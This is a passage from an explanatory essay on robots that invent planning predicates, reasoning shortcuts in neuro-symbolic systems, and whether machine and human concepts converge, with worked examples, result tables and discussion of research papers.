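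JugTilted is harder to judge, even with the code. It is true if a feature called "rot" differs from zero by more than 0.1, and a comment in the program says this assumes that zero means upright. But the jug can start at a random rotation, and the robot has to twist it before picking it up, so "rot" may record which way the handle points. If so, an upright jug with its handle turned away would count as tilted. The predicate does have some connection to tilting, since it becomes true in three of the four operators for pouring. Still, an overseer would need to know how the simulator defines "rot" before writing a rule about tilted jugs.

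In one experiment, some blocks were too heavy for the robot to lift. Liang and colleagues first made the light and heavy blocks of different materials, such as wood and metal. The VLM proposed IsWood and IsMetal, which a person might well have chosen too, but it couldn't apply them consistently enough to the simulated images. White and black blocks also caused trouble, so the researchers finally used green and red ones.

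A vocabulary printed for this domain has IsBlack as a precondition for picking up a block. The name is accurate, because the program queries the VLM on whether the block is black. But colour matters only because the white blocks are heavy. If somebody painted a heavy block black, the planner would treat it as a block the robot can lift.

### The same problem with a better-sounding name

ExoPredicator extends this approach to things that happen without the robot, such as water heating up or dominoes knocking each other over. A language model proposes concepts from a demonstration and turns them into code. The system prefers predicates that help the planner find, with less effort, plans similar to successful demonstrations. To focus on learning how events unfold, Liang and colleagues skipped image recognition and gave the programs the object features they needed. This rules out errors in reading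 an image, but a predicate's name can still be wrong.

In a domino puzzle where the red target dominoes are too heavy to topple, one of the invented predicates is IsImmovable. The prompt for learning from failed attempts suggests that colours may stand for hidden properties such as being too heavy, so the program for IsImmovable may just test for red. It would then be the reverse of IsBlack, since its name describes a physical property but its classifier detects a colour. IsImmovable is riskier for an overseer because a rule about immovable dominoes looks sensible, whereas a robot that picks up only black blocks looks odd enough to raise questions.

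ExoPredicator solved nearly all the test tasks in three of its five domains and over 80% in the other two. One of the harder domains involved filling jugs at a tap and boiling the water without spilling any. Water spills if the tap is running with nothing under it or with a full jug under it. The system learned only the first condition. If an overseer added the rule "never spill water", the planner could accept a plan that left a full jug under a running tap.

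The design of the system probably contributed to this. It assumes that each effect has one cause, so two ways of spilling water need a single predicate that covers both. The researchers' vocabulary includes one, called NoJugAtFaucetOrAtFaucetAndFilled. But the prompt instructs the language model to avoid predicates that combine others with "and", "or" or "not". This keeps the proposals simple and readable, but also discourages the predicate that the planner needed.

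The prompts also forbid predicates based on distance or proximity, unless the object features already include the relation. A language model that follows these instructions, however good it is, would not propose WithinReach(person, robot) based on their positions.

### UniPred: a guess about effects

UniPred uses a language model to guess which actions switch a new predicate on or off, but not to determine when the predicate is true. The language model makes this guess by filling in missing parts of the operators. A neural network then trains on the guess, as in IVNTR. The language model receives a score from 0 to 100 based on the network's errors and revises its guess. The finished predicates have labels such as P_toy_table_0, which lists only the types of object involved.

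Wang and colleagues tested how much the meaning of words helps by removing the names of the actions and known predicates from the prompt. Averaged over three simulated domains, success on new tasks barely changed (91.9% without names, 92.3% with them). But learning took 5.2 hours instead of 1.6, because the language model took longer to find good effects without the English words. Good planning results are therefore weak evidence that a predicate means the same thing as the word behind it.

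Wang and colleagues also compared UniPred with pix2pred on images of two real tabletop tasks, cleaning a table and retrieving objects from clutter. Without specially engineered prompts, pix2pred didn't propose HandEmpty and other key predicates, so they gave it the correct predicates and left only the labelling to the VLM.

| System | New table-cleaning tasks solved | New retrieval tasks solved |
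|---|---|---|
| pix2pred with the correct predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with correct labels for one relation | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |

The middle row shows Near(robot, box), which accounted for much of the difference and is the predicate most similar to WithinReach in these experiments. The comparison somewhat favours UniPred, because its networks had trained on 20 demonstrations from each domain, while the VLM had no such training. Even so, a correct vocabulary with correct names was clearly not enough.

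UniPred's classifiers make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues tested InBox and HandEmpty on 100 real images each, with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The classifiers did poorly at first, especially on HandEmpty. After training on many artificially altered copies of the original training images, accuracy reached 97% for InBox and 88% for HandEmpty. On the real robot, most of UniPred's remaining failures came from misclassified atoms in situations unlike the training data.

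### Naming a predicate after its invention

A language model can also name a predicate that another program has invented. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* tried this with hand-written logical rules that contained unnamed predicates, and found the approach promising. It suits logic learning, where predicates have readable definitions. If two clauses define inv as true of mothers and of fathers, a language model can easily suggest "parent", and anyone can check the name against those clauses.

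Naming a predicate is harder when its definition and its role suggest different names. In Silver and colleagues' painting task, for example, P4 tested a widget's position but served as "not put away yet". A language model given only the definition might suggest LowYPosition, which is accurate but nearly useless to an overseer. If it were also given the operators, it might suggest NotPutAway, which is much more helpful but hides the dependence on position. If the predicate were a neural network, the language model would have to choose a name from the operators and examples alone.

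ADVENT runs proposed definitions in Prolog, a logic programming language, which catches any that give wrong answers on the examples, however good their names are. But some of its predicates were still too specific. A definition of "parent" that covered only mothers would pass every test if the examples contained no fathers, and a reader relying on the name would miss the gap.

### Does a readable name make a predicate interpretable?

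Athalye and colleagues describe the predicates in their models as interpretable, and Liang and colleagues list improved interpretability among VisualPredicator's advantages. Neither paper reports testing interpretability with people. Their experiments measure how many tasks the robot solves and how much planning this takes.

There is still a good case for the claim. A name gives people something to check. If a predicate is supposed to mean HandEmpty, they can photograph empty and full hands and count the errors, as Wang and colleagues did. They can't do this for P9 until they have worked out what it is supposed to mean. In pix2pred, the VLM also receives the name as part of the question. A VLM has learned from a great deal of human language, so its answer to "is the patty cooked?" will probably be closer to ordinary usage than a threshold that happened to speed up planning.

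But a name can also make people less likely to check whether the predicate matches it. This is the danger in McDermott's "wishful mnemonics", and it is greatest when the predicate works well in the robot's usual tasks. Passing the question to a VLM also ties the meaning of every predicate to one model. If an engineer replaces the VLM, all the classifiers change, while the names, the operators and the overseer's rules stay the same.

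Better models will remove only some of these problems. pix2pred's experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes about jugs and valves, but better vision won't reveal a faulty motor inside an intact juicer or a hand outside the camera's view. It also won't correct an operator that lets the robot pick up an apple it has already juiced.

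Researchers may not always want predicates to stay close to human ideas, either. Wang and colleagues list human prior knowledge as a limitation because it constrains what UniPred can discover, and they hope future systems will find useful abstractions that people would not have expected. A language model could still give such a predicate a familiar name, but the name would leave out whatever was unfamiliar about the predicate, even if that was what made it useful.

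## Can a system solve its task perfectly with concepts that mean the wrong thing?

A predicate can have a sensible English name and still be true in the wrong cases. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, have analysed a simpler version of this problem mathematically. In their systems, people supply the symbols and the rules, and the machine learns only what each symbol means, that is, which images make it true. If the machine can learn wrong meanings even here, the problem is harder for invented predicates, because the machine also chooses the symbols and nobody has decided in advance what they should mean.

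A typical system has two parts. A neural network takes an image and predicts which concepts, or predicates, apply to it, such as "there is a pedestrian" or "the light is red". Fixed rules then turn these concepts into an answer, such as "stop". Labelling every concept in thousands of images takes a lot of work, so people usually label only the answers, and training adjusts the network until the rules produce those answers.

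Sometimes the network reaches the right answers through the wrong concepts, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analyse this failure in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They found shortcuts difficult to deal with, and concluded that this casts doubt on how far people can trust and interpret existing systems.

### Swapping 0 and 1

The smallest example uses pictures of two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The rule is exclusive-or, so the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

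| Digits in the picture | Correct answer | Digits the network reads | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The answers agree in every row. 1 − a differs from 1 − b exactly when a differs from b, so no pair of digits can reveal the swap. More labelled pairs or a better network wouldn't help, because the correct reading and the swapped one always get the same score.

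With addition, however, if the same network reads both digits, mistaking 1s for 0s would make it answer 0 for a picture of two 1s, when the correct sum is 2. So whether the answers can reveal a wrong meaning depends on the rule.

### A pedestrian and a red light

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. It learns from dashcam images labeled "stop" or "go". A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians always gives the right answer, since either one is a reason to stop. Even if the training images include every combination of pedestrians and lights, the confusion never leads to a wrong answer.

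Now suppose engineers put the same network in an ambulance and add a new rule. In an emergency, the ambulance may drive through a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the rules let the ambulance drive on. The new rule is sensible, and the network still does its old task as well as before.

The confusion also matters before anyone changes the rules. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. An engineer might prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, but the proof would be about the symbol, as with WithinReach in the first section.

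Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only want correct answers to the original task. An overseer usually wants more, because a new safety rule uses the old symbols in a way that the training task did not.

Agents that act over many steps have the same problem. Marconato and colleagues describe an environment where an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while always avoiding lava. The task treats the pickaxe and the gem alike, so the agent can learn to mistake each for the other without losing any reward. This confusion can do damage later, when a new task needs only one of them. Confusing the gem with lava would affect the agent's reward, because lava is the only thing it has to avoid.

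### Satisfying a rule by detecting nothing

Some systems use a rule to teach a network a concept without labels. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, study a task in which a network must learn to recognise digits, but none of the labelled images shows a 6. The network is given the rule "if the picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". It can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down picture. The "if" part is then always false, so the network learns nothing about 6s.

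A safety rule used this way would have the same loophole. If training penalises a robot's network whenever "never move while a person is within reach" is false, the network can avoid the penalty by never detecting a person.

Takemura and Inoue's remedy is to tie each output of the network to a single logical atom, so that when a rule is violated, the correction goes directly to the output responsible. This reduced both kinds of shortcut in their experiments, but they tested it only on handwritten digits.

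### Measuring the concepts on real driving images

BDD-OIA is a dataset of real dashcam images labeled with the actions a car should take. It also includes 21 yes-or-no concepts that explain those actions. According to Marconato and colleagues, systems can predict the actions with high accuracy while confusing pedestrians with red lights.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how well DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with a probabilistic version of Prolog, recognised the concepts themselves. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most of a network's detections are correct and it finds most of the cases it should. Without any concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 0.08 out of 1.

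The action accuracy and the concept score come from different experiments, and part of the low concept score may come from ordinary recognition errors, since street scenes are hard to interpret. But Andolfi and Giunchiglia also measured collapse, the extent to which a network merges different concepts into one, and found it to be 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shortcuts would be expected to cause such merging, because a network can correctly predict that a car should stop without distinguishing between the reasons for stopping.

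### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the combination of concepts that an image really shows, and let α(g) be the combination that the network reports. The rules, β, turn a combination into an answer. The network gives the right answers in training if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α that pass this test, minus 1 for the correct mapping. This count assumes that every image shows its concepts clearly, that each combination has only one correct answer, and that the network always assigns a single reading.

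For exclusive-or, the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the answer 0. A network that processes the whole picture can report either combination for either picture, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The two combinations with the answer 1 also give 4, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately, it has four options: read both digits correctly, swap them, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two always lead to the answer 0, so the swap is the only shortcut.

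In general, if M combinations have the same answer, they multiply the number of mappings by M^M. Suppose the car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations of these concepts means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". If all eight occur in training, 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give perfect answers, and all but one are shortcuts. The labels "stop" and "go" therefore determine little about what the concepts mean, although many of the shortcuts are bizarre and the count doesn't measure how likely a network is to learn any of them.

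Shortcuts exist whenever a wrong mapping passes the test. Whether one does depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the mappings the network can learn, and anything training rewards besides correct answers. A rule that gives every combination a different answer rules out shortcuts if all the combinations occur in training. For example, if the digits a and b are each 0 or 1, the rule 2a + b gives each of the four combinations a different answer.

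### Eight ways to read four symbols

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for shortcuts as a puzzle. In their example, a network has to assign the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, A, B, C and D, using each number once. The intended assignment is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3. The rules require only that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight assignments of (A, B, C, D) satisfy them:

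```
(0,1,2,3)  (0,2,1,3)  (3,1,2,0)  (3,2,1,0)
(1,0,3,2)  (1,3,0,2)  (2,0,3,1)  (2,3,0,1)
```

Seven of the eight assignments are shortcuts. If a person confirms that B is 1, then C must be 2, and only two assignments remain. Confirming that A is 0 leaves only the right one. Any method needs at least two such labels to guarantee the right assignment, because one label has only four possible values, too few to distinguish eight assignments.

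Takemura and colleagues show that shortcuts can exist even when swapping any two concepts would break a rule, so checking every pair does not rule them out. Suppose three kinds of image stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, counting round from 2 to 0. Swapping any two numbers in the correct assignment (0, 1, 2) breaks a rule, but shifting all three gives (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1), which both satisfy the rules.

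Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions would guarantee a single solution. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) takes up this question and argues that shortcuts are the same failure if they differ only by a symmetry of the rules, such as this shift.

### How hard is it to prove that there are none?

Takemura and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a system has no shortcuts is coNP-complete when the system has explicit rules and as many concepts as network outputs. A computer can quickly check that a proposed shortcut satisfies the rules. But when no shortcut exists, there may be no comparably short proof of that, and every known method requires an enormous search in the worst case.

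Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the ways to make an arbitrary logical formula true. The proof turns any such formula into a learning problem with exactly one shortcut for each way of making the formula true. Finding the smallest set of extra facts that would remove all shortcuts is NP-hard, at least when engineers must choose from a fixed list of facts.

These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Takemura and colleagues searched for shortcuts in eight tasks from rsbench, a test suite for this problem, and stopped counting at 10,000. Every search took less than a second. Five of the tasks were:

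| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if the network must use each concept exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (exclusive-or) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits from 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of digits from 0 to 9) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

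For the last two tasks, the researchers used only a handful of made-up examples, and they simplified Kandinsky. The full training data would rule out some of these shortcuts, so these counts don't apply to the real datasets. Still, their repair program had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs in the driving task, one at a time, before the shortcuts disappeared, and by then the rules no longer saved any work.

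### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the images with the concepts they show. This takes a lot of work, and labeling only some of them may not be enough. A flexible network can fit the labels for the combinations of concepts in its training data and still get others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are 2²¹, or about two million.

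A vision-language model could provide the labels more cheaply, as in pix2pred, but Marconato and colleagues warn that this would train the system on that model's mistakes.

A network's architecture can reduce the number of labels needed. If the network reads each digit separately, a label for a 4 in one picture also helps with 4s in every other picture. In a street scene, the system first has to find the separate objects, and the tools for this make mistakes.

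### Adding rules and tasks

Another remedy is to add a training rule that the network breaks when it confuses two concepts. For example, engineers could add the rule that a light is never red and green at the same time. If some training images show a pedestrian while the light is green, a network that mistakes the pedestrian for a red light will break this rule. This method needs no concept labels, but somebody has to think of the right rule, and sometimes there is none to add. In a task that involves adding digits, for instance, engineers can't change the rules of addition to make the digits easier to learn.

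Training on several tasks at once has a similar effect, because a wrong meaning has to give the right answers in all of them. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, where the network reads each handwritten digit separately. One shortcut reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. They add a second task to see which shortcuts survive. Listing all the possible readings gives these totals:

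| What the network must get right | Readings that work | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 60 | 59 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| The sum and the product | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, because neither depends on the order of the digits. So Marconato and colleagues are mistaken when they state that the sum and the product together leave only the correct reading. The comparison is also needed. If experts on shortcuts can overlook one in an example with four digits, an overseer shouldn't expect to find them all by inspection.

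More varied data can work as well as more tasks. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the original two leaves only the correct reading. The first fixes the meaning of 5, and the meanings of 4, 3 and 2 follow. But each extra task or example needs its own labels, and it is often unclear which would help. For a driving system, the useful examples would be situations where a pedestrian and a red light call for different actions, which may be rare or dangerous.

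### Rebuilding the image

Reconstruction doesn't need concept labels. It adds a second network, like the decoder in Latplan, that redraws the image from the concepts. If the first network maps both 2 and 5 to 4, the second can't reproduce both digits from the same concept, so training penalises the merger.

Reconstruction does not prevent a consistent swap of two concepts. If the network labels every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the decoder learns to draw a 0 when it receives a 1. Reconstruction also makes the system larger and harder to train, and it is impractical for street scenes, where a decoder can't redraw a pedestrian without first separating the person from the background.

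### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use labels more efficiently. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype. To classify a new image, the system gives each concept a probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the image's distance from that concept's prototype. If an image is at distance 1 from the prototype for "4" and distance 2 from the prototype for "9", and these are the only options, the system gives "4" a probability of about 95%.

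In an ordinary network, a few labelled images have little influence compared with thousands of unlabelled ones, which push the network towards any interpretation of the concepts that satisfies the rules. When the network uses prototypes, each correction from an unlabelled image also depends on how close that image is to the labelled examples.

The researchers tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, whose training data contain only some combinations of digits, and on Kand-Logic, which involves patterns of shapes and colours. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic.

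They also compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. Besides DeepProbLog, they used Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks, which work with degrees of truth. The table gives the F1 scores for concepts:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Reconstruction | 7% | 1% | 5% |
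| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Reward for using all concepts about equally often | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| The three remedies above together | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| Prototypes | 96% | 98% | 95% |

Part of the improvement comes from the labelled examples. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained ordinary networks on the same examples, plus more than 150 altered copies, before the main training, DeepProbLog reached 55% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 91% on Kand-Logic. So the prototypes helped a lot with digits but hardly at all with shapes and colours.

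The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that all images of the same concept lie closer to one prototype than to any other. If they do, labelling a single example is as good as labelling the concept in every image where it occurs. This assumption is plausible for handwritten digits, since most 4s look alike, but much less so for a reason to stop the car, which might be a small figure at the edge of a busy street.

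The results on BDD-OIA were much weaker. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised the F1 score for concepts from 0.08 to 0.16, and the scores varied a lot between runs. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, which means the network merged fewer concepts, but it still got most of them wrong, so an overseer could not base a rule about pedestrians on them.

### Finding the doubtful concepts

If engineers can't remove all the shortcuts, they may still find out which concepts are affected. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for using different concepts. One network might mistake pedestrians for red lights and another might do the opposite, but all of them have to recognise green lights to answer correctly. Disagreement between the networks therefore shows which concepts the task does not determine. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks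 are enough in practice, and that people can save effort by labelling only the concepts on which the networks disagree.

A single network gives no such warning. It tends to be very confident about its concepts even when they are wrong.

### What if the machine also learns the rules?

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the rules. A system that invents predicates usually learns its own rules or operators too, so a wrong concept and a wrong rule can together give the right answer. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut, and note that joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Concept labels help less here, because a network can recognise the concepts well while the system still learns the wrong rules.

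Some of these shortcuts are harmless. If a machine invents two symbols that nobody has named, it doesn't matter which one stands for 0 and which for 1, as long as the rules are consistent. A person can look at some examples afterwards and attach the right names. But renaming can't help if the machine has merged two concepts, or if a symbol means something like "exactly one of lights 1 and 2 is on".

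Language models can fail in a similar way. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which models had to write both the concepts and the program for a task. The models achieved high accuracy even though their symbols were poorly grounded.

Prototypes are also harder to use with invented predicates, because somebody has to choose the labelled examples. A person can easily find a picture of a 4 or a red triangle, but not an example of a predicate as obscure as the painting robot's P9. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one concept in Kand-Logic without an example, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 94% to 65%, and with two it fell to 42%.

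## Is there reason to expect machines and people to arrive at the same concepts?

Reasoning shortcuts are possible because an answer such as "stop" or "go" tests very little of what a network has learned. A machine that has to predict a great deal about the world has less room for odd concepts. Some researchers expect such a machine to end up with roughly the concepts people use, even if nobody teaches it any. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

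### The argument and its premises

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* begins with the premise that, for most things, very little of the information about them matters at a distance. A wooden block contains more than 10²⁴ atoms, but someone who wants to know whether a tower will fall needs only the block's size, weight and position. In a talk, Wentworth argued that something like this must be true quite often for science to work as it does. If the swing of a pendulum depended on the exact state of every object in the building, nobody could have found a law for it.

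The next premise is that very different learners will find the same summaries. No learner can track 10²⁴ atoms, so one that has to predict falling towers will probably track size, weight and position instead. The last premise is that human concepts, such as "tree" or "pencil", are mostly summaries of this kind.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) support the premise about human concepts by noting that babies often need only a handful of examples to learn a word. Each yes-or-no example can at best halve the number of possible meanings, so five examples can single out one meaning from at most 32. The baby must therefore have a short list of likely meanings before hearing the word.

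This is good evidence that babies and adults divide up the world in similar ways, but weaker evidence that a robot would, because babies have human brains, eyes and hands. A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* writes that people form different abstractions across languages, cultures and academic fields, even though their brains are nearly identical.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, separates the hypothesis from one mathematical account of it, based on redundant information. The mathematics could be right even if machines rarely converge on human concepts, and wrong even if they often do.

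### What the natural latents theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. These could be photographs of one scene from two angles. Each agent explains the observations with hidden variables, or latents, and the two may have chosen completely different ones. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

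- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an approximate example. Someone can measure it from any moderately large portion of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in another portion some distance away.

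By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob chooses that satisfies mediation. Mediation means that Bob's latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. This includes Alice's latent, because either observation alone is enough to determine it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Bob could use the photograph X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ adds nothing about X₁ once X₁ is known. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's even then, X₁ alone must determine it. The same argument applies to X₂, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

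Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem also covers approximate ones. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

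The example fails if each batch has only one flip. If every bias is equally likely, the two flips agree only two thirds of the time. The bias still satisfies mediation, but it can't be determined from a single flip, and no other latent meets both conditions exactly. Many things people want to talk about may not meet both conditions either.

For predicates, the most useful part of the theorem is that the human concept has to satisfy only the redundancy condition, and the machine's latent only the mediation condition. Each photograph shows whether block b1 is on block b2. So if a machine's internal state accounts for everything the photographs share, it contains enough information to determine On(b1, b2).

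But that information need not form a separate symbol. If Latplan's 200 bits are enough to reconstruct a photograph perfectly, they satisfy mediation and determine every concept that the photograph reveals, but no single bit has to mean On. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theorem also has little bearing on most invented planning predicates. A planner's abstract state is designed to leave out whatever doesn't help with planning, so it will rarely account for everything two observations share. For example, a kitchen robot whose tasks never depend on a pan's temperature may have no predicate from which anyone could infer it.

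### Do neural networks converge in practice?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each image, they found the ten images with the most similar lists, and for its caption, the ten captions with the most similar lists. They then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten images. The overlap was larger for better language models.

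Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such comparisons can inflate the similarity scores of large models. Longer lists of numbers raise some scores even when two models have nothing in common. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled captions produce.

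The researchers tested 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares all the distances between items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other but not on how close they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also questioned the agreement about neighbours in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). With the original 1,024 items, the overlap for one pair of models was 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance. Among 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.8%. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car, because there is nothing better. In a huge one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of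 car. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so a test that uses ten neighbours is stricter in the larger set. This explains at least part of the fall, but the agreement may still be coarse. Shi and colleagues also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend, so they consider convergence on overall distances an open question.

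*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence in another structure, the shortest network of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this is mostly the same evidence.

All this counts against the idea that networks could organise the world in any way. But a predicate needs a boundary, and two models can represent the same pictures as similar while drawing the boundary in different places. Details also matter more for safety than for sorting pictures. A hand 2 cm from a blade and a hand 20 cm from it fit the same broad category and the same caption, but a safety predicate may need to distinguish them.

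Some of the agreement may also come from human interests rather than from the structure of the world. People wrote the captions and the language models' training text, and they took the photographs, usually of things they found worth photographing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related worry that the apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations.

A planning robot needs concepts for what its actions change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence on such concepts as largely unexplored.

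### Grue, and why simplicity doesn't settle it

Goodman's "grue", from the first section, shows that data alone can't determine which concept is the human one. Suppose a robot could meet 30 different situations and has labels for 20 of them. A predicate can be true or false in each of the other 10, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 predicates fit the labels perfectly. Each additional unlabeled situation doubles that number.

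Goodman argued that choosing the simplest predicate doesn't settle the matter, because which one is simplest depends on the words you start with. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of grue has to mention whether somebody has observed the object before now. But Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so green would seem more complicated to them.

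Simplicity therefore depends on the starting vocabulary, and a machine's may be unlike ours. In the earlier kitchen example, Silver and colleagues' program would keep the test of a pan's position and discard the test of its temperature, because the position test is simpler in the program's grammar.

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used a word. They have relied on "green" in many successful predictions and never on "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. This may justify human habits, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to share them, and a newly invented predicate has no record of past use.

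The natural latents theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, so it does not address this problem. Someone who expects the next emerald to be green and someone who expects it to be grue make different predictions. Wentworth and Lorell start instead from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's puzzle that two theories can make identical predictions and still have entirely different internal structures.

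### Why a mug is as much like a knife as like a cup

Another argument against convergence is Satosi Watanabe's 1969 ugly duckling theorem. According to the theorem, without some bias, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Take four objects: a mug, a cup, a glass and a knife. If all that matters about a predicate is which objects it is true of, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, from the one that is true of nothing to the one that is true of everything. A predicate that is true of both the mug and the cup can still be true or false of the glass, and true or false of the knife. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. The same reasoning works for any other pair:

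| Pair | The four predicates true of both, each given as the objects it covers |
|---|---|
| Mug and cup | mug, cup |
| | mug, cup, glass |
| | mug, cup, knife |
| | mug, cup, glass, knife |
| Mug and knife | mug, knife |
| | mug, cup, knife |
| | mug, glass, knife |
| | mug, cup, glass, knife |

Every pair also has four predicates that are false of both objects and eight that are true of only one. So if similarity means the number of shared predicates, the mug is exactly as similar to the knife as it is to the cup. The same holds for n objects, where each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

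People disagree with this because some predicates matter more to them than others. "Mug, cup, glass" is the set of things one can drink from, while "mug, glass, knife" has no obvious use. Sorting objects requires giving some predicates more weight than others. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's grue problem.

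The theorem shows that a learner needs a bias to learn anything useful, but not that different learners have different biases. Whether a program's bias resembles the human one is an empirical question.

### Different bodies and different jobs

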